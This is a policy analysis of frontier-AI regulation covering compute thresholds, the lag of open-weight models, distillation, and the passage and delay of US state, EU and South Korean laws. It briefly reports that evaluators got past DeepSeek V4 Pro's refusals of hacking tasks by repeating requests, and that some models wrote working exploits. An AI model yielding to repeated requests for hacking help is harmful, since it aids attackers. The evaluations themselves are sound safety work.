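Companies seldom publish how much compute they used to train a model. When a developer discloses the number of parameters and the amount of training text, or the chips and the time they ran, Epoch AI calculates the compute directly. Otherwise it often estimates the compute from test scores. When it checked that method on models with known totals, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. With an error of that size, GPT-5's true total could be anywhere from 3 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26, a range that includes the American threshold. Epoch AI also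 listed 22 models that it thought were below 10^25 but couldn't be sure about.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how the counts would grow. They projected that total computing for AI would rise about 4.1-fold a year, assigned 30 to 40 percent of it to training models for release, and divided that share among large and small models in the same proportions as from 2017 to 2023. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions. The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year and the range containing 90 percent of the results.

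| End of | Over 10^25 FLOP | Over 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The forecast for the lower threshold has held up as far as anyone can check. Epoch AI counted 33 definite and 22 possible models in mid-2025, which fits well with the forecast of 45 by the end of that year. For the higher threshold, 10^26, the forecast implied at least ten or so models by mid-2026, but the law firm Crowell & Moring reported only a handful.

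Either the largest training runs have grown more slowly than Kumar and Manning expected, or outsiders can no longer see them. The second explanation probably accounts for much of the difference. Epoch AI's 2026 data include no compute figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and companies whose computing budgets were multiplying are unlikely to have stopped training bigger models.

These figures count models, but a regulator deals with companies. In mid-2025, developers with models above 10^25 had just under three each on average. If that ratio held, about 30 companies would be responsible for the 81 models forecast above 10^26 in 2028. That is far more than the five to ten Ball and Ramakrishnan had in mind. Some would be in China, though, and Kumar and Manning point out that neither American nor European rules would apply to models offered only there.

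The $500 million revenue test then exempts some of these companies from the heavier duties. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put the 2025 revenue of the Chinese developer Z.ai at $105 million, about a fifth of the threshold. Yet CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out in June 2026. Large conglomerates aren't exempt in this way because the state laws count affiliates' revenue, so Amazon's shopping business alone puts it over the threshold.

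### How far open-weight models trail

Most of the close followers that an American regulator can't practically reach are Chinese, and most of the best Chinese models are open-weight. How far open-weight models trail the frontier is therefore a fair proxy for how far Chinese models do. On the same day in April 2026, Alibaba released a closed model, Qwen 3.6 Max, and Moonshot released an open-weight one, Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI scored them at 150 and 152, respectively. The proxy is imperfect because American companies also publish weights, and a narrow rule could cover those companies.

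Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models trailed closed ones on 3 December 2026. For each open-weight model, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The top open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 points, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The top closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

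This lag grows by a day every day until the next open release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the company itself was closer still, because it had been offering the model as a service since October. Which date matters depends on the hazard. Defenders need the date of the weights to know when anyone can run the model without safeguards, while the date the service launched is better for judging who first builds a dangerous capability.

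Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed leading closed models by an average of four months from January to May 2026, compared with three months from 2023 to October 2025. For each day, it found the last date when the leading closed model was no better than that day's best open-weight model, allowing for statistical error in the scores. When it required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the same data gave a gap of six months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated the gap at 4.4 months using the evaluator METR's measurements of the length of task that a model can complete half the time.

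Government testers have found larger gaps. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields, chosen in advance, and estimated the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

On a scale where a model solves a task half the time if its ability equals the task's difficulty, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about level with GPT-5, then eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek itself reported, the model was about level with American models only two months old. Other measurements of the same model fall in between. *How far behind is open-source AI?* used an Artificial Analysis index and found the smallest gap on its record. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking skills.

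| Evidence on DeepSeek V4 Pro | Lag |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks DeepSeek reported | About 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 2.2 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| AISI's simulated attack on a company network | More than 7 months |
| CAISI's five fields | About 8 months |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. Developers can tune a model to do well on public benchmarks, and older benchmarks stop distinguishing good models from better ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 percent on a public mathematics test and GPT-5.5 scored 100, but on a programming test that CAISI had kept private, they scored 44 and 78. *How far behind are open models?* compared eight private benchmarks with nine public ones and found lags of eight to ten months on the private tests and four to six on the public ones. The private tests deserve more weight for a rule about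 hazards, because a real attack, like a private test, has no published answers that a developer can train a model on.

Cyber tests come closest to measuring a hazard directly. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap between open-weight and frontier models at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for October.

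A model can also be closer to the frontier in general ability than in hacking. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's measure when its weights came out in July. The newsletter Interconnects took the release as a sign that the gap had shrunk from 6–9 months to 3–5. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly below the newest frontier models. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported overall scores of 32.2 percent for Kimi K3 and an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models.

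Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did better. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that it matched the leading closed models from June on three simulated networks, a lag of four or five months.

A model several months behind the frontier can still do damage. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that Epoch AI placed six to seven months behind, turned Firefox security fixes that users hadn't yet received into working exploits for roughly $1,000 each. AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but that repeating the request a few times got past the refusal. The White House's voluntary review of frontier models for cyber risk reportedly doesn't cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

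All of these comparisons use closed models that outsiders can test, so they probably understate how far ahead the leaders are. If a leader uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and a follower releases its own models at once, a measured gap of three months is really a gap of six. This understatement matters most for a rule on internal use, because the first company to reach a hazardous capability may have it well before it shows up in any index.

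### How much followers depend on leaders

A follower can learn from a leader by distillation (training on the outputs of the leader's model), by reading or guessing its methods, or by stealing its work. Regulation affects each of these differently. Distillation needs a steady supply of outputs, so a rule that keeps a new model inside the company prevents followers from distilling it. No later rule can take back a method that has already been published. Thieves can copy even an unreleased model, but they have nothing new to steal if the leader has stopped developing.

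DeepSeek's work illustrates how much distillation can save. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) describes how the company improved its V3 model by training it on the outputs of a stronger one, R1, reportedly at much lower cost than without distillation. DeepSeek put V3's direct development cost below $6 million, excluding the cost of R1. Because both models were DeepSeek's, the case demonstrates the technique but doesn't show how much Chinese companies owe to American ones.

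Methods also spread quickly. By Raschka's measure, DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model like OpenAI's o1, took 130 days to match the first closed model at its level. Interconnects described R1 as an extremely quick change of direction by a Chinese company, and Kimi K3 as good execution in known areas such as data, algorithms and training tools. On that account, a pause in America might have slowed Kimi K3 less than R1, because R1 depended heavily on someone else having shown that reasoning models worked and Kimi K3 relied less on any recent American idea.

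The stability of the gap does not show that followers depend on frontier developers. Epoch AI's average has stayed at three or four months for more than three years of rapid progress. We would expect this if followers were copying, but also if both groups were buying better chips each year and reading the same research. In Mozilla's data, open models are improving faster than closed ones, doubling the length of task they can handle every 3.9 months, against 5.5 for closed models. That could be because copying is easier than inventing, or because the followers' resources have increased.

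A better test would be a case in which the leader withheld its work while others caught up. The nearest is Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview in April 2026, which left outsiders little output to train on. By the autumn, an open-weight model from Moonshot had still reached the level of the later Mythos 5 on AISI's new tests. But in April OpenAI had started selling access to GPT-5.5, which made a similar jump in hacking ability, so Moonshot may have learned from that model, or from neither.

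Theft is even harder to assess from this kind of evidence. A company that stole a training method has good reason to present the result as its own, and its benchmark score would be the same if it had developed the method itself.

### Why a fixed compute threshold loses its grip

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training. Epoch AI's data allow a rough estimate of the rate. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in March 2023. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, scored somewhat higher on Epoch AI's capability index after about 3.3 × 10^24. That is 6.4 times less compute in 21 months, or a fall of about 2.8-fold a year. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor r each year, the time it takes to fall tenfold is:

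years = ln 10 / ln r

If r = 3, a round number close to the estimate of 2.8, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need 10^25 FLOP in 2.1 years. If r = 2.8, the same drop takes 2.2 years. One pair of models is weak evidence of a trend, and 2.8 is more likely too low than too high because V3 was the better model.

More recent pairs differ by much more. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5, scored within two points of it with about an eleventh of the estimated compute. That difference is too large to be a normal half-year of progress, and probably reflects different training choices, perhaps some distillation, and error in the GPT-5 estimate.

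Even among models released in the same month, compute can be a poor guide to ability. By Epoch AI's estimates, xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, while Alibaba used a hundredth of that for a Qwen3 model released 16 days later. Grok 4 scored 147 and the Qwen3 model scored 146. A law with the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have covered only Grok 4. The Grok 4 estimate is speculative, but it would have to be too high by a factor of five to bring the model below that threshold, and by a further factor of ten to bring it near Qwen3.

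The compute used in the largest training runs has been growing four- to fivefold a year, or tenfold in about a year and a half, according to the figures that Kumar and Manning cite. Both errors of a fixed threshold, covering models behind the frontier and missing capable ones trained with little compute, therefore grow with time. Raising the threshold fixes the first error but worsens the second.

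SB 53 counts reinforcement learning towards the total, which makes it less of a difficulty, at least on paper, but the total excludes computing at the time of use. AISI let each model process up to 100 million tokens per run in its simulated network attack, 40 times the limit for an attempt at one of its short tasks. That sort of effort is coming to require less computing power. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its stock of AI computing power grew 2.6-fold.

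What a law counts toward its threshold also matters. Casper and colleagues recommend including abandoned training runs, the creation of training data and the training of any teacher model, since a company could otherwise move most of its work into whatever the law exempts. They would exclude open models that a developer downloads for free, mainly because nobody can trace what went into them. They suggest still counting a developer's own recent releases, so that it can't publish a half-finished model and then build on it without counting the earlier work. A company that downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro and improved it would therefore start its count from zero.

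### What each kind of test misses

| Test | What it misses | How to update it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed training compute | Efficient and distilled models; computing at the time of use | Change the number, which can correct only one of its two errors |
| Compute relative to the largest run | The same, plus hazardous models that have dropped behind | Adjusts by itself if the regulator knows the largest run |
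| Company revenue | Well-funded start-ups and low-revenue followers | Change the dollar figure |
| Research spending | Followers that copy cheaply | Change the dollar figure as budgets grow |
| Measured capability | Abilities that nobody tests for or that a model hides | Write new tests continually |

A relative compute threshold could suit a small agency because the number of new models it covers each year may stay small and steady. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was that 14 to 16 new models a year would fall within a factor of ten of the largest training run, with no upward trend through 2028. The 90 percent ranges were wide, from six or seven models to 35. But a model that could help someone build a weapon doesn't become less dangerous when competitors train bigger ones and it falls below the threshold.

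Dollar thresholds also become outdated. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing from July to September 2026, some of it to serve customers, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. SB 27's threshold of $1 billion a year in research spending is therefore low for today's leaders, and might have missed Anthropic in 2023. A company that now spends $100 million a year would cross it in 20 months if its spending grew fourfold a year, as Anthropic's has. A spending test is still harder to avoid than a revenue test, because a company can delay earning revenue but can't easily train frontier models without paying for chips.

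*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the frontier by performance, as general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best. Every lag reported above for a leading open-weight model is under a year. A law with this definition would cover Amazon, as well as Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek if it could reach them. That would close much of the gap that worries critics of narrow rules. However, the law would need trusted tests, and the conflicting estimates of DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag, two months and eight months, suggest how much companies near the one-year cutoff would argue about which tests to use.

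Casper and colleagues want compute and cost to trigger duties independently, so that a company has to stay below both thresholds to escape. The state laws and SB 27 instead apply their main duties only to companies that exceed both a compute threshold and a dollar threshold. This keeps small firms out, as intended, but it also lets a capable developer escape by staying below either threshold.

### The range of gap and dependence

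For late 2026, three to eight months is a reasonable range for L. General indexes support the lower end, and private and cyber tests support the middle and upper parts. The true figure could be higher because of leaders' unreleased models. The evidence on c is too weak to support a narrow range. It is compatible with followers that barely depend on the leaders, with c = 0.5 (the value that Gan's assumption of heavy copying implies), and with higher values.

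The next table applies the catch-up formula to these figures. It shows how many months later a hazardous capability first arrives when a rule delays the leaders by 2, 6, 12 or 24 months.

| Leaders' delay | L = 3, c = 0 | L = 3, c = 0.5 | L = 8, c = 0 | L = 8, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 months | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 12 months | 3 | 9 | 8 | 12 |
| 24 months | 3 | 15 | 8 | 20 |

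A rule that slows the leaders by two months delays the capability by the full two months anywhere in this range. A rule that slows them by a year could delay it by as little as three months or as much as twelve. For a two-year halt, the uncertainty about c matters more than the uncertainty about L, and nobody has measured c well.

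## How long narrow and broad laws have taken to pass and take effect

The delay a rule can cause depends partly on when its first duty takes effect. The three narrow laws that American states have passed take 6 to 21 months from their first text to the date their first duty takes effect. Three broad laws, from Colorado, South Korea and the European Union, take 20 to 79 months. This fits the common claim that narrow laws are faster. But Colorado's legislature passed its broad AI Act in four weeks, less time than any legislature took to pass a narrow law, and the act has still not taken effect.

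### The dates

It is hard to say when a bill began, because legislators often put new text into an old bill. California's SB 53 began in January 2025 as a bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Its transparency duties for frontier developers date from 9 July, when Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced them. Illinois's SB 315 started as a lending bill. Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Senate passed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) reports that a floor amendment replaced its entire text. The AI proposal goes back to SB 3312, a bill with the same title that BillTrack50's *IL SB3312* (2026) dates to 3 February 2026.

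The EU AI Act has two rows in the table because its rules for general-purpose models were added later than the rest. The European Commission's draft of April 2021 had no such rules, and the European Parliament added detailed ones in June 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. These rules are the closest the Act comes to a narrow measure, since they cover every developer of a general-purpose model but impose the heavier duties only on the largest.

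South Korea's AI Basic Act is mainly a broad law on high-impact uses and generative AI, with some safety duties for the largest models. The National Assembly merged 19 bills to make it. Earlier versions had lapsed when the previous Assembly's term ended in May 2024, so the timeline here starts in mid-2024.

| Rules | First text | Final passage | First binding duty | First power to fine | Later changes |
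|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (narrow) | 7 Feb 2024 | 29 Aug 2024 | None | None | Veto on 29 Sept 2024 |
| SB 53, California (narrow) | 9 July 2025 | 13 Sept 2025 | 1 Jan 2026 | 1 Jan 2026 | None |
| RAISE Act, New York (narrow) | 27 Mar 2025 | 12 June 2025 | 1 Jan 2027 | 1 Jan 2027 | Rewrite signed 27 Mar 2026 |
| SB 315, Illinois (narrow) | 3 Feb 2026 | 29 May 2026 | 1 Jan 2027 | 1 Jan 2027 | None |
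| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 14 June 2023 | 21 May 2024 | 2 Aug 2025 | 2 Aug 2026 | No general delay |
| Colorado AI Act (broad) | 10 Apr 2024 | 8 May 2024 | 1 Jan 2027, first set for 1 Feb 2026 | 1 Jan 2027 | Delay in Aug 2025, replacement in May 2026 |
| AI Basic Act, South Korea (broad) | Mid-2024 | 26 Dec 2024 | 22 Jan 2026 | Jan 2027 at the earliest | Grace period for fines |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses (broad) | 21 Apr 2021 | 21 May 2024 | 2 Dec 2027, first set for 2 Aug 2026 | 2 Dec 2027 | Delay in July 2026 |

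The next table converts the dates into months. Its last column shows how far the first duty's start date was pushed back after the legislature passed the law.

| Rules | First text to passage | Passage to first duty | Total | Slippage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 5.8 | 0 |
| SB 315 | 3.8 | 7.1 | 10.9 | 0 |
| RAISE Act | 2.5 | 18.7 | 21.2 | 9 |
| EU general-purpose models | 11.2 | 14.4 | 25.6 | 0 |
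| AI Basic Act | About 7 | 12.9 | About 20 | 0 |
| Colorado AI Act | 0.9 | 31.8 | 32.7 | 11 |
| EU high-risk uses | 37.0 | 42.4 | 79.4 | 16 |

The figure for Illinois understates how long the state's law takes to come fully into effect. From January 2027, developers must report safety incidents, publish reports on new models and protect whistleblowers, and large developers must also file a disclosure statement or face a penalty of $1,000 a day. But the Illinois General Assembly delayed the heaviest duties, the safety framework and the audit, for another year, until 22.9 months after the first text.

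Suppose again that a hazardous capability is 18 months away. On SB 53's timetable, a rule proposed today would take effect twelve months before the capability arrives. On the Illinois timetable, the first duties would take effect seven months before it arrives, but the framework and audit requirements would come too late. Every other timetable in the table runs past month 18. That includes the timetable for New York's narrow law, so a narrow law can also come too late.

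### Colorado's quick vote and long wait

*Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024) was the first broad state law on AI. A senator introduced it on 10 April 2024, the House passed it 41 to 22 on 8 May, and the governor signed it on 17 May. It required developers and users of AI in areas such as hiring and lending to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Legislators gave them until February 2026 to comply because so many organisations had to prepare.

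Opponents of Colorado's AI Act used the time before it took effect to seek changes. Governor Jared Polis called a special session in August 2025, but legislators failed to agree on changes and instead postponed the start to 30 June 2026. The bill went from introduction to signature in three days, according to Plural's *Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems* (2025). Akin's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025) reports that Polis was worried about high costs for businesses and for state and local governments. Public bodies also use software to make decisions about people, so a broad law can lead the government that passed it to oppose it. A rule that covers only companies that train frontier models doesn't give the government that reason to oppose it.

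Then xAI sued, and the US Department of Justice joined the case on xAI's side. On 27 April 2026 a federal magistrate judge blocked the state from enforcing the Act, as McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026) reports. Four days later legislators introduced a replacement, based on six months' work by a task force the governor had convened. It passed the Senate 34–1 and the House 57–6. The Colorado General Assembly's summary of the replacement lists another concession to companies. Until 2030 the attorney general must give a company 60 days' notice, and a chance to fix the problem where possible, before taking it to court.

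The broad law passed easily but was hard to keep. Its breadth made a long preparation period reasonable, but that period also gave opponents two years to change the law.

### Two timetables inside the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act allows a cleaner comparison than Colorado and California, where differences between the states are mixed up with the breadth of their laws. The same EU institutions passed the narrower rules for general-purpose models and the broader rules for high-risk uses on the same day. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Duties for general-purpose models applied 12 months later, on schedule, although developers of models already on the market got two more years. The high-risk rules were due after 24 months for stand-alone uses such as screening job applicants, and after 36 months for AI inside products such as medical devices.

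In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to delay the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the start for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first of the old deadlines. Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* called this "the very last minute". The delay favoured companies that had waited over those that had already spent money to meet the original deadlines.

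The Omnibus explains the delay in its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of a European law. The technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, as were guidance and the national authorities meant to supervise the rules. Legislators wrote that keeping the original date without these in place would have raised costs by more than could be justified.

Those reasons have a lot to do with breadth. The high-risk rules apply to exam marking, credit scoring, border control, medical devices and much else, so they need many standards and a supervisor in each of the 27 member states. The general-purpose rules have one supervisor, the Commission's AI Office. Their main guidance, a voluntary code of practice, also came late, in July 2025 instead of May. But the Commission had few companies to deal with, and it didn't postpone the duties.

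This is the best evidence that narrow rules bind sooner, but it has weaknesses. Business groups and several governments wanted the delay for competitiveness reasons, and the official reasons come from the institutions that chose it. The Commission also couldn't fine general-purpose developers until August 2026, so their duties were hard to enforce for a year.

The delay will extend past the new deadlines for some high-risk systems. A company that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before its deadline can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design.

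The Omnibus also shows that a broad rule can pass quickly. It bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent, regardless of who supplies the systems. That ban is as broad as any rule in the Act, and it took at most eight months to go from proposal to law. A ban on one obvious harm needs fewer technical standards than a duty to manage every risk of an exam-marking system.

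### What California gave up between SB 1047 and SB 53

SB 1047, California's first frontier bill, combined strict duties with narrow coverage. Wiener introduced it in February 2024, and both houses passed it by the end of August, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. Most of its duties would have started on 1 January 2025, a year before SB 53's.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | No general ban |
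| Ability to shut a model down completely | Required before training | Not required |
| Companies that rent out large computing clusters | Had to identify big customers | No duties |
| Independent audit | Yearly from 2026 | Optional |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Maximum fine for a first violation | 10% of the cost of training compute, for the most serious cases | $1 million |

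SB 1047 could have slowed developers directly by making them hold back any model they could not show was reasonably safe. SB 53 lets each company make that decision under its own framework. SB 1047's shutdown requirement was among its most controversial parts, according to CSIS, and none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan included it.

After the veto, Newsom set up a working group of academics, whose final report in June 2025 recommended a "trust, but verify" approach. Wiener based SB 53 on the report and said the bill wrote into law promises that leading developers had already made. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published safety frameworks before any state required them, so they had already done much of the work of complying. This helps explain how the duties could start less than four months after the vote.

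Legislators then cut the milder bill further. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) lists the changes made to answer opponents:

- The bill lost its independent audits, which would have started in 2030.
- The revenue line for the heavier duties rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, or from 2 percent to 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company above the new line.
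- The attorney general lost the power to update which developers the law covers.
- Risk assessments of internal use became confidential.
- Contractors lost their protection as whistleblowers.

The last two changes matter most for hazardous development. A contractor who tests an unreleased model may see a problem before anyone else outside the core team. Confidential assessments can't reassure rivals that a company is holding back.

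The same analysis records a 37–0 state Senate vote for SB 53, but senators cast it in the spring, before Wiener added the frontier rules, so it doesn't show unanimous support for those rules. The last large set of amendments appeared in print days before the final hearing in September, and the committee's staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

### How New York rewrote the RAISE Act

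New York made a similar trade after its legislature had voted. The RAISE Act was introduced in the Senate on 27 March 2025 and passed on 12 June, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953* (2025). The version that passed covered developers that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models. It also barred them from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act* (2025). As written, it was the strictest frontier rule that any American legislature had passed since SB 1047, and it would have taken effect 90 days after the governor signed it.

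A New York governor can take months to act on a bill, and Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to decide on the state's AI safety bill. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* predicted that the technology industry would lobby against it, as it had against SB 1047, and noted that the longer timetable left more room to negotiate. Hochul signed the bill on 19 December on condition that legislators replace it. In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews attributed the changes to pressure from the industry and the sponsors' opposing wish for stronger rules.

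The replacement, signed on 27 March 2026, repealed the original article and enacted a new one. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026) describes the result as closer to California's law, with fewer companies covered and lower penalties. The new article dropped the ban on deploying a dangerous model and moved the start date from March 2026 to January 2027. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

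The sponsors still got some of what they wanted. New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) lists what New York has that California lacks, including a new office in the Department of Financial Services that can write rules and charges developers for its costs. The office might later tighten the law through its rules without another vote in the legislature, although it can't add a ban that the statute leaves out.

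Weakening New York's RAISE Act secured a signature, but the weaker law takes effect nine months later than the stronger one would have. The act was delayed almost as long as Colorado's law, which is the clearest sign that narrow coverage doesn't prevent delay.

Illinois legislators kept the audit requirement but delayed the first audit until 2028. California had dropped audits from SB 53, and New York had dropped them from the RAISE Act after what CSIS called "fierce opposition".

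### Whether narrow coverage explains the speed

Some of the difference comes from what the laws require, not just how many organisations they cover. California's SB 53 required a few companies to do roughly what they had already promised, while Colorado's first law imposed new duties on thousands of organisations. Colorado's second law helps a little to separate the effect of breadth from the effect of the duties, because it is about as broad as the first but much milder. Legislators introduced it on 1 May 2026 and its duties start on 1 January 2027, eight months later. That is faster than the narrow laws in New York and Illinois, and only two months slower than California's.

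Both SB 53 and the second Colorado law had a head start, the latter from a task force and two years of argument. Counted from the first text of SB 1047, California took 22.8 months to put a frontier duty into force. Counted the same way, Colorado will have taken 32.7 months. The narrow law is still faster, but by about ten months rather than the 27 months in the table.

The type of legislature also affects how long a law takes to pass. The EU needs agreement between a parliament and 27 governments, and its high-risk rules took 37 months to pass. No American state took more than seven months to pass any of the bills in the table, narrow or broad. State legislatures have short sessions, so a bill tends to pass or fail within a few months. South Korea's national law passed in about seven months and took effect about 20 months after the first text, slightly sooner than the RAISE Act will. However,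 the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year, which is another way of postponing a broad law.

This comparison uses eight sets of rules from six legislatures. Most of them passed, so the comparison can't show how often narrow and broad bills fail. Michigan's HB 4668, a narrow bill with mandatory audits, was not close to approval in mid-2026, according to CSIS. The broad Texas bill HB 1709 failed.

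The evidence suggests that legislatures don't vote on narrow laws sooner than on broad ones. After the vote, narrow and mild laws tend to take effect sooner, because fewer companies need guidance and those covered already do much of what the law requires. Nobody knows yet how long a narrow and strict law takes, because no governor has signed either American example with its strict duties intact.

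### Who supported and opposed each kind of law

Narrow laws can draw opposition from beyond the companies they cover, as SB 53 did. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce, whose members mostly sell things other than AI, said it would oppose the bill unless legislators amended it, as did two technology trade associations, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. Small businesses that a law exempts may still belong to associations that oppose it, perhaps because those businesses expect the next law to include them.

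Narrow coverage divided the industry. Anthropic supported SB 53, as did labour unions, civil society organisations and AI safety groups. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the earlier SB 1047, while Elon Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for amendments to that bill and then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

The opponents of frontier rules were few, but they still had influence. The RAISE Act's sponsors said that technology lobbyists and venture capitalists spent millions of dollars trying to defeat or weaken it. Sponsors have a reason to exaggerate the opposition they overcame, but the bill's rewrite suggests that the lobbying had an effect. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, likewise linked the weakening of SB 53 to industry lobbying.

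Opposition to Colorado's law was wider and included the governor who had signed it. The 2024 Act had exempted some industries from the start, treating many insurers and banks as compliant if they already followed comparable rules from their own regulators. Broad laws seem to attract many opponents who each want an exemption or a delay, while narrow laws attract a few who focus on the strictest duties. Colorado's legislators agreed first to delay their law and then to weaken it, while California's began by weakening theirs.

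In a Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults in spring 2025, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result, while 9 percent preferred to develop it as quickly as possible. The question didn't ask which companies the rules should bind, so the results don't show whether people prefer narrow or broad rules. Someone worried about data security might well want the rules to cover every business that holds personal data. To find out which kind voters prefer, a pollster would have to offer both in the same question and state the drawbacks of each.

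It is even harder to tell from elections whether voters prefer narrow or broad AI laws. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, which changes who will write any federal AI law, but neither party campaigned on whether to regulate only frontier developers or AI companies more broadly.

### Federal pre-emption

Congress could undo every American law in the table through pre-emption, its power to override state law. Its first serious attempt failed in 2025, when the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a large budget bill. The ban would have applied to both narrow and broad laws, so it united supporters of both against it.

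President Trump then tried to block state AI laws without Congress. His executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states with "onerous" ones. Hochul still signed the RAISE Act a week later, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, but a lawsuit can stop one. In Colorado, the Justice Department intervened before the judge issued the order. Colorado's broad law was the easier target, partly because it was due to take effect within months.

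The latest proposal would instead affect narrow laws most. The Great American AI Act is a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to Newsweek, it would create a federal framework and, for three years after enactment, override state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Much of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 fits that description. Colorado's law would probably survive because it concerns decisions about jobs, loans and housing, even though it does much less about hazardous development.

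Nobody had formally introduced the draft by early December 2026, and a new Congress meets on 3 January. A Democratic majority could pair pre-emption with stronger federal duties or drop it. Any bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

A late start date makes a law more vulnerable to a bar. A three-year bar enacted at any time in 2027 would block Illinois's framework and audit duties before they took effect and keep them blocked until 2030. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, so by then developers would have published their frameworks and the state would have received some reports.

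Illinois's SB 315 lets a developer satisfy the state's rules by following federal ones, but only if those are substantially equivalent or stricter and include independent audits. This would spare companies from doing the same work twice, but it wouldn't stop Congress from overriding the state law with a weaker one. SB 315 similarly overrides cities by allowing only the state to regulate frontier models.

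## The June 2026 federal restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI models

The US Commerce Department restricted two AI models in a single evening, whereas state laws on frontier AI took months to bind anyone. On 12 June 2026 the department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for every customer within hours. The department lifted the restriction 18 days later. The restriction was about as narrow as a measure can be, since it bound a single company. It kept users from the models, but there is little sign that it slowed the development of the next ones.

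### How a voluntary review led to a shutdown

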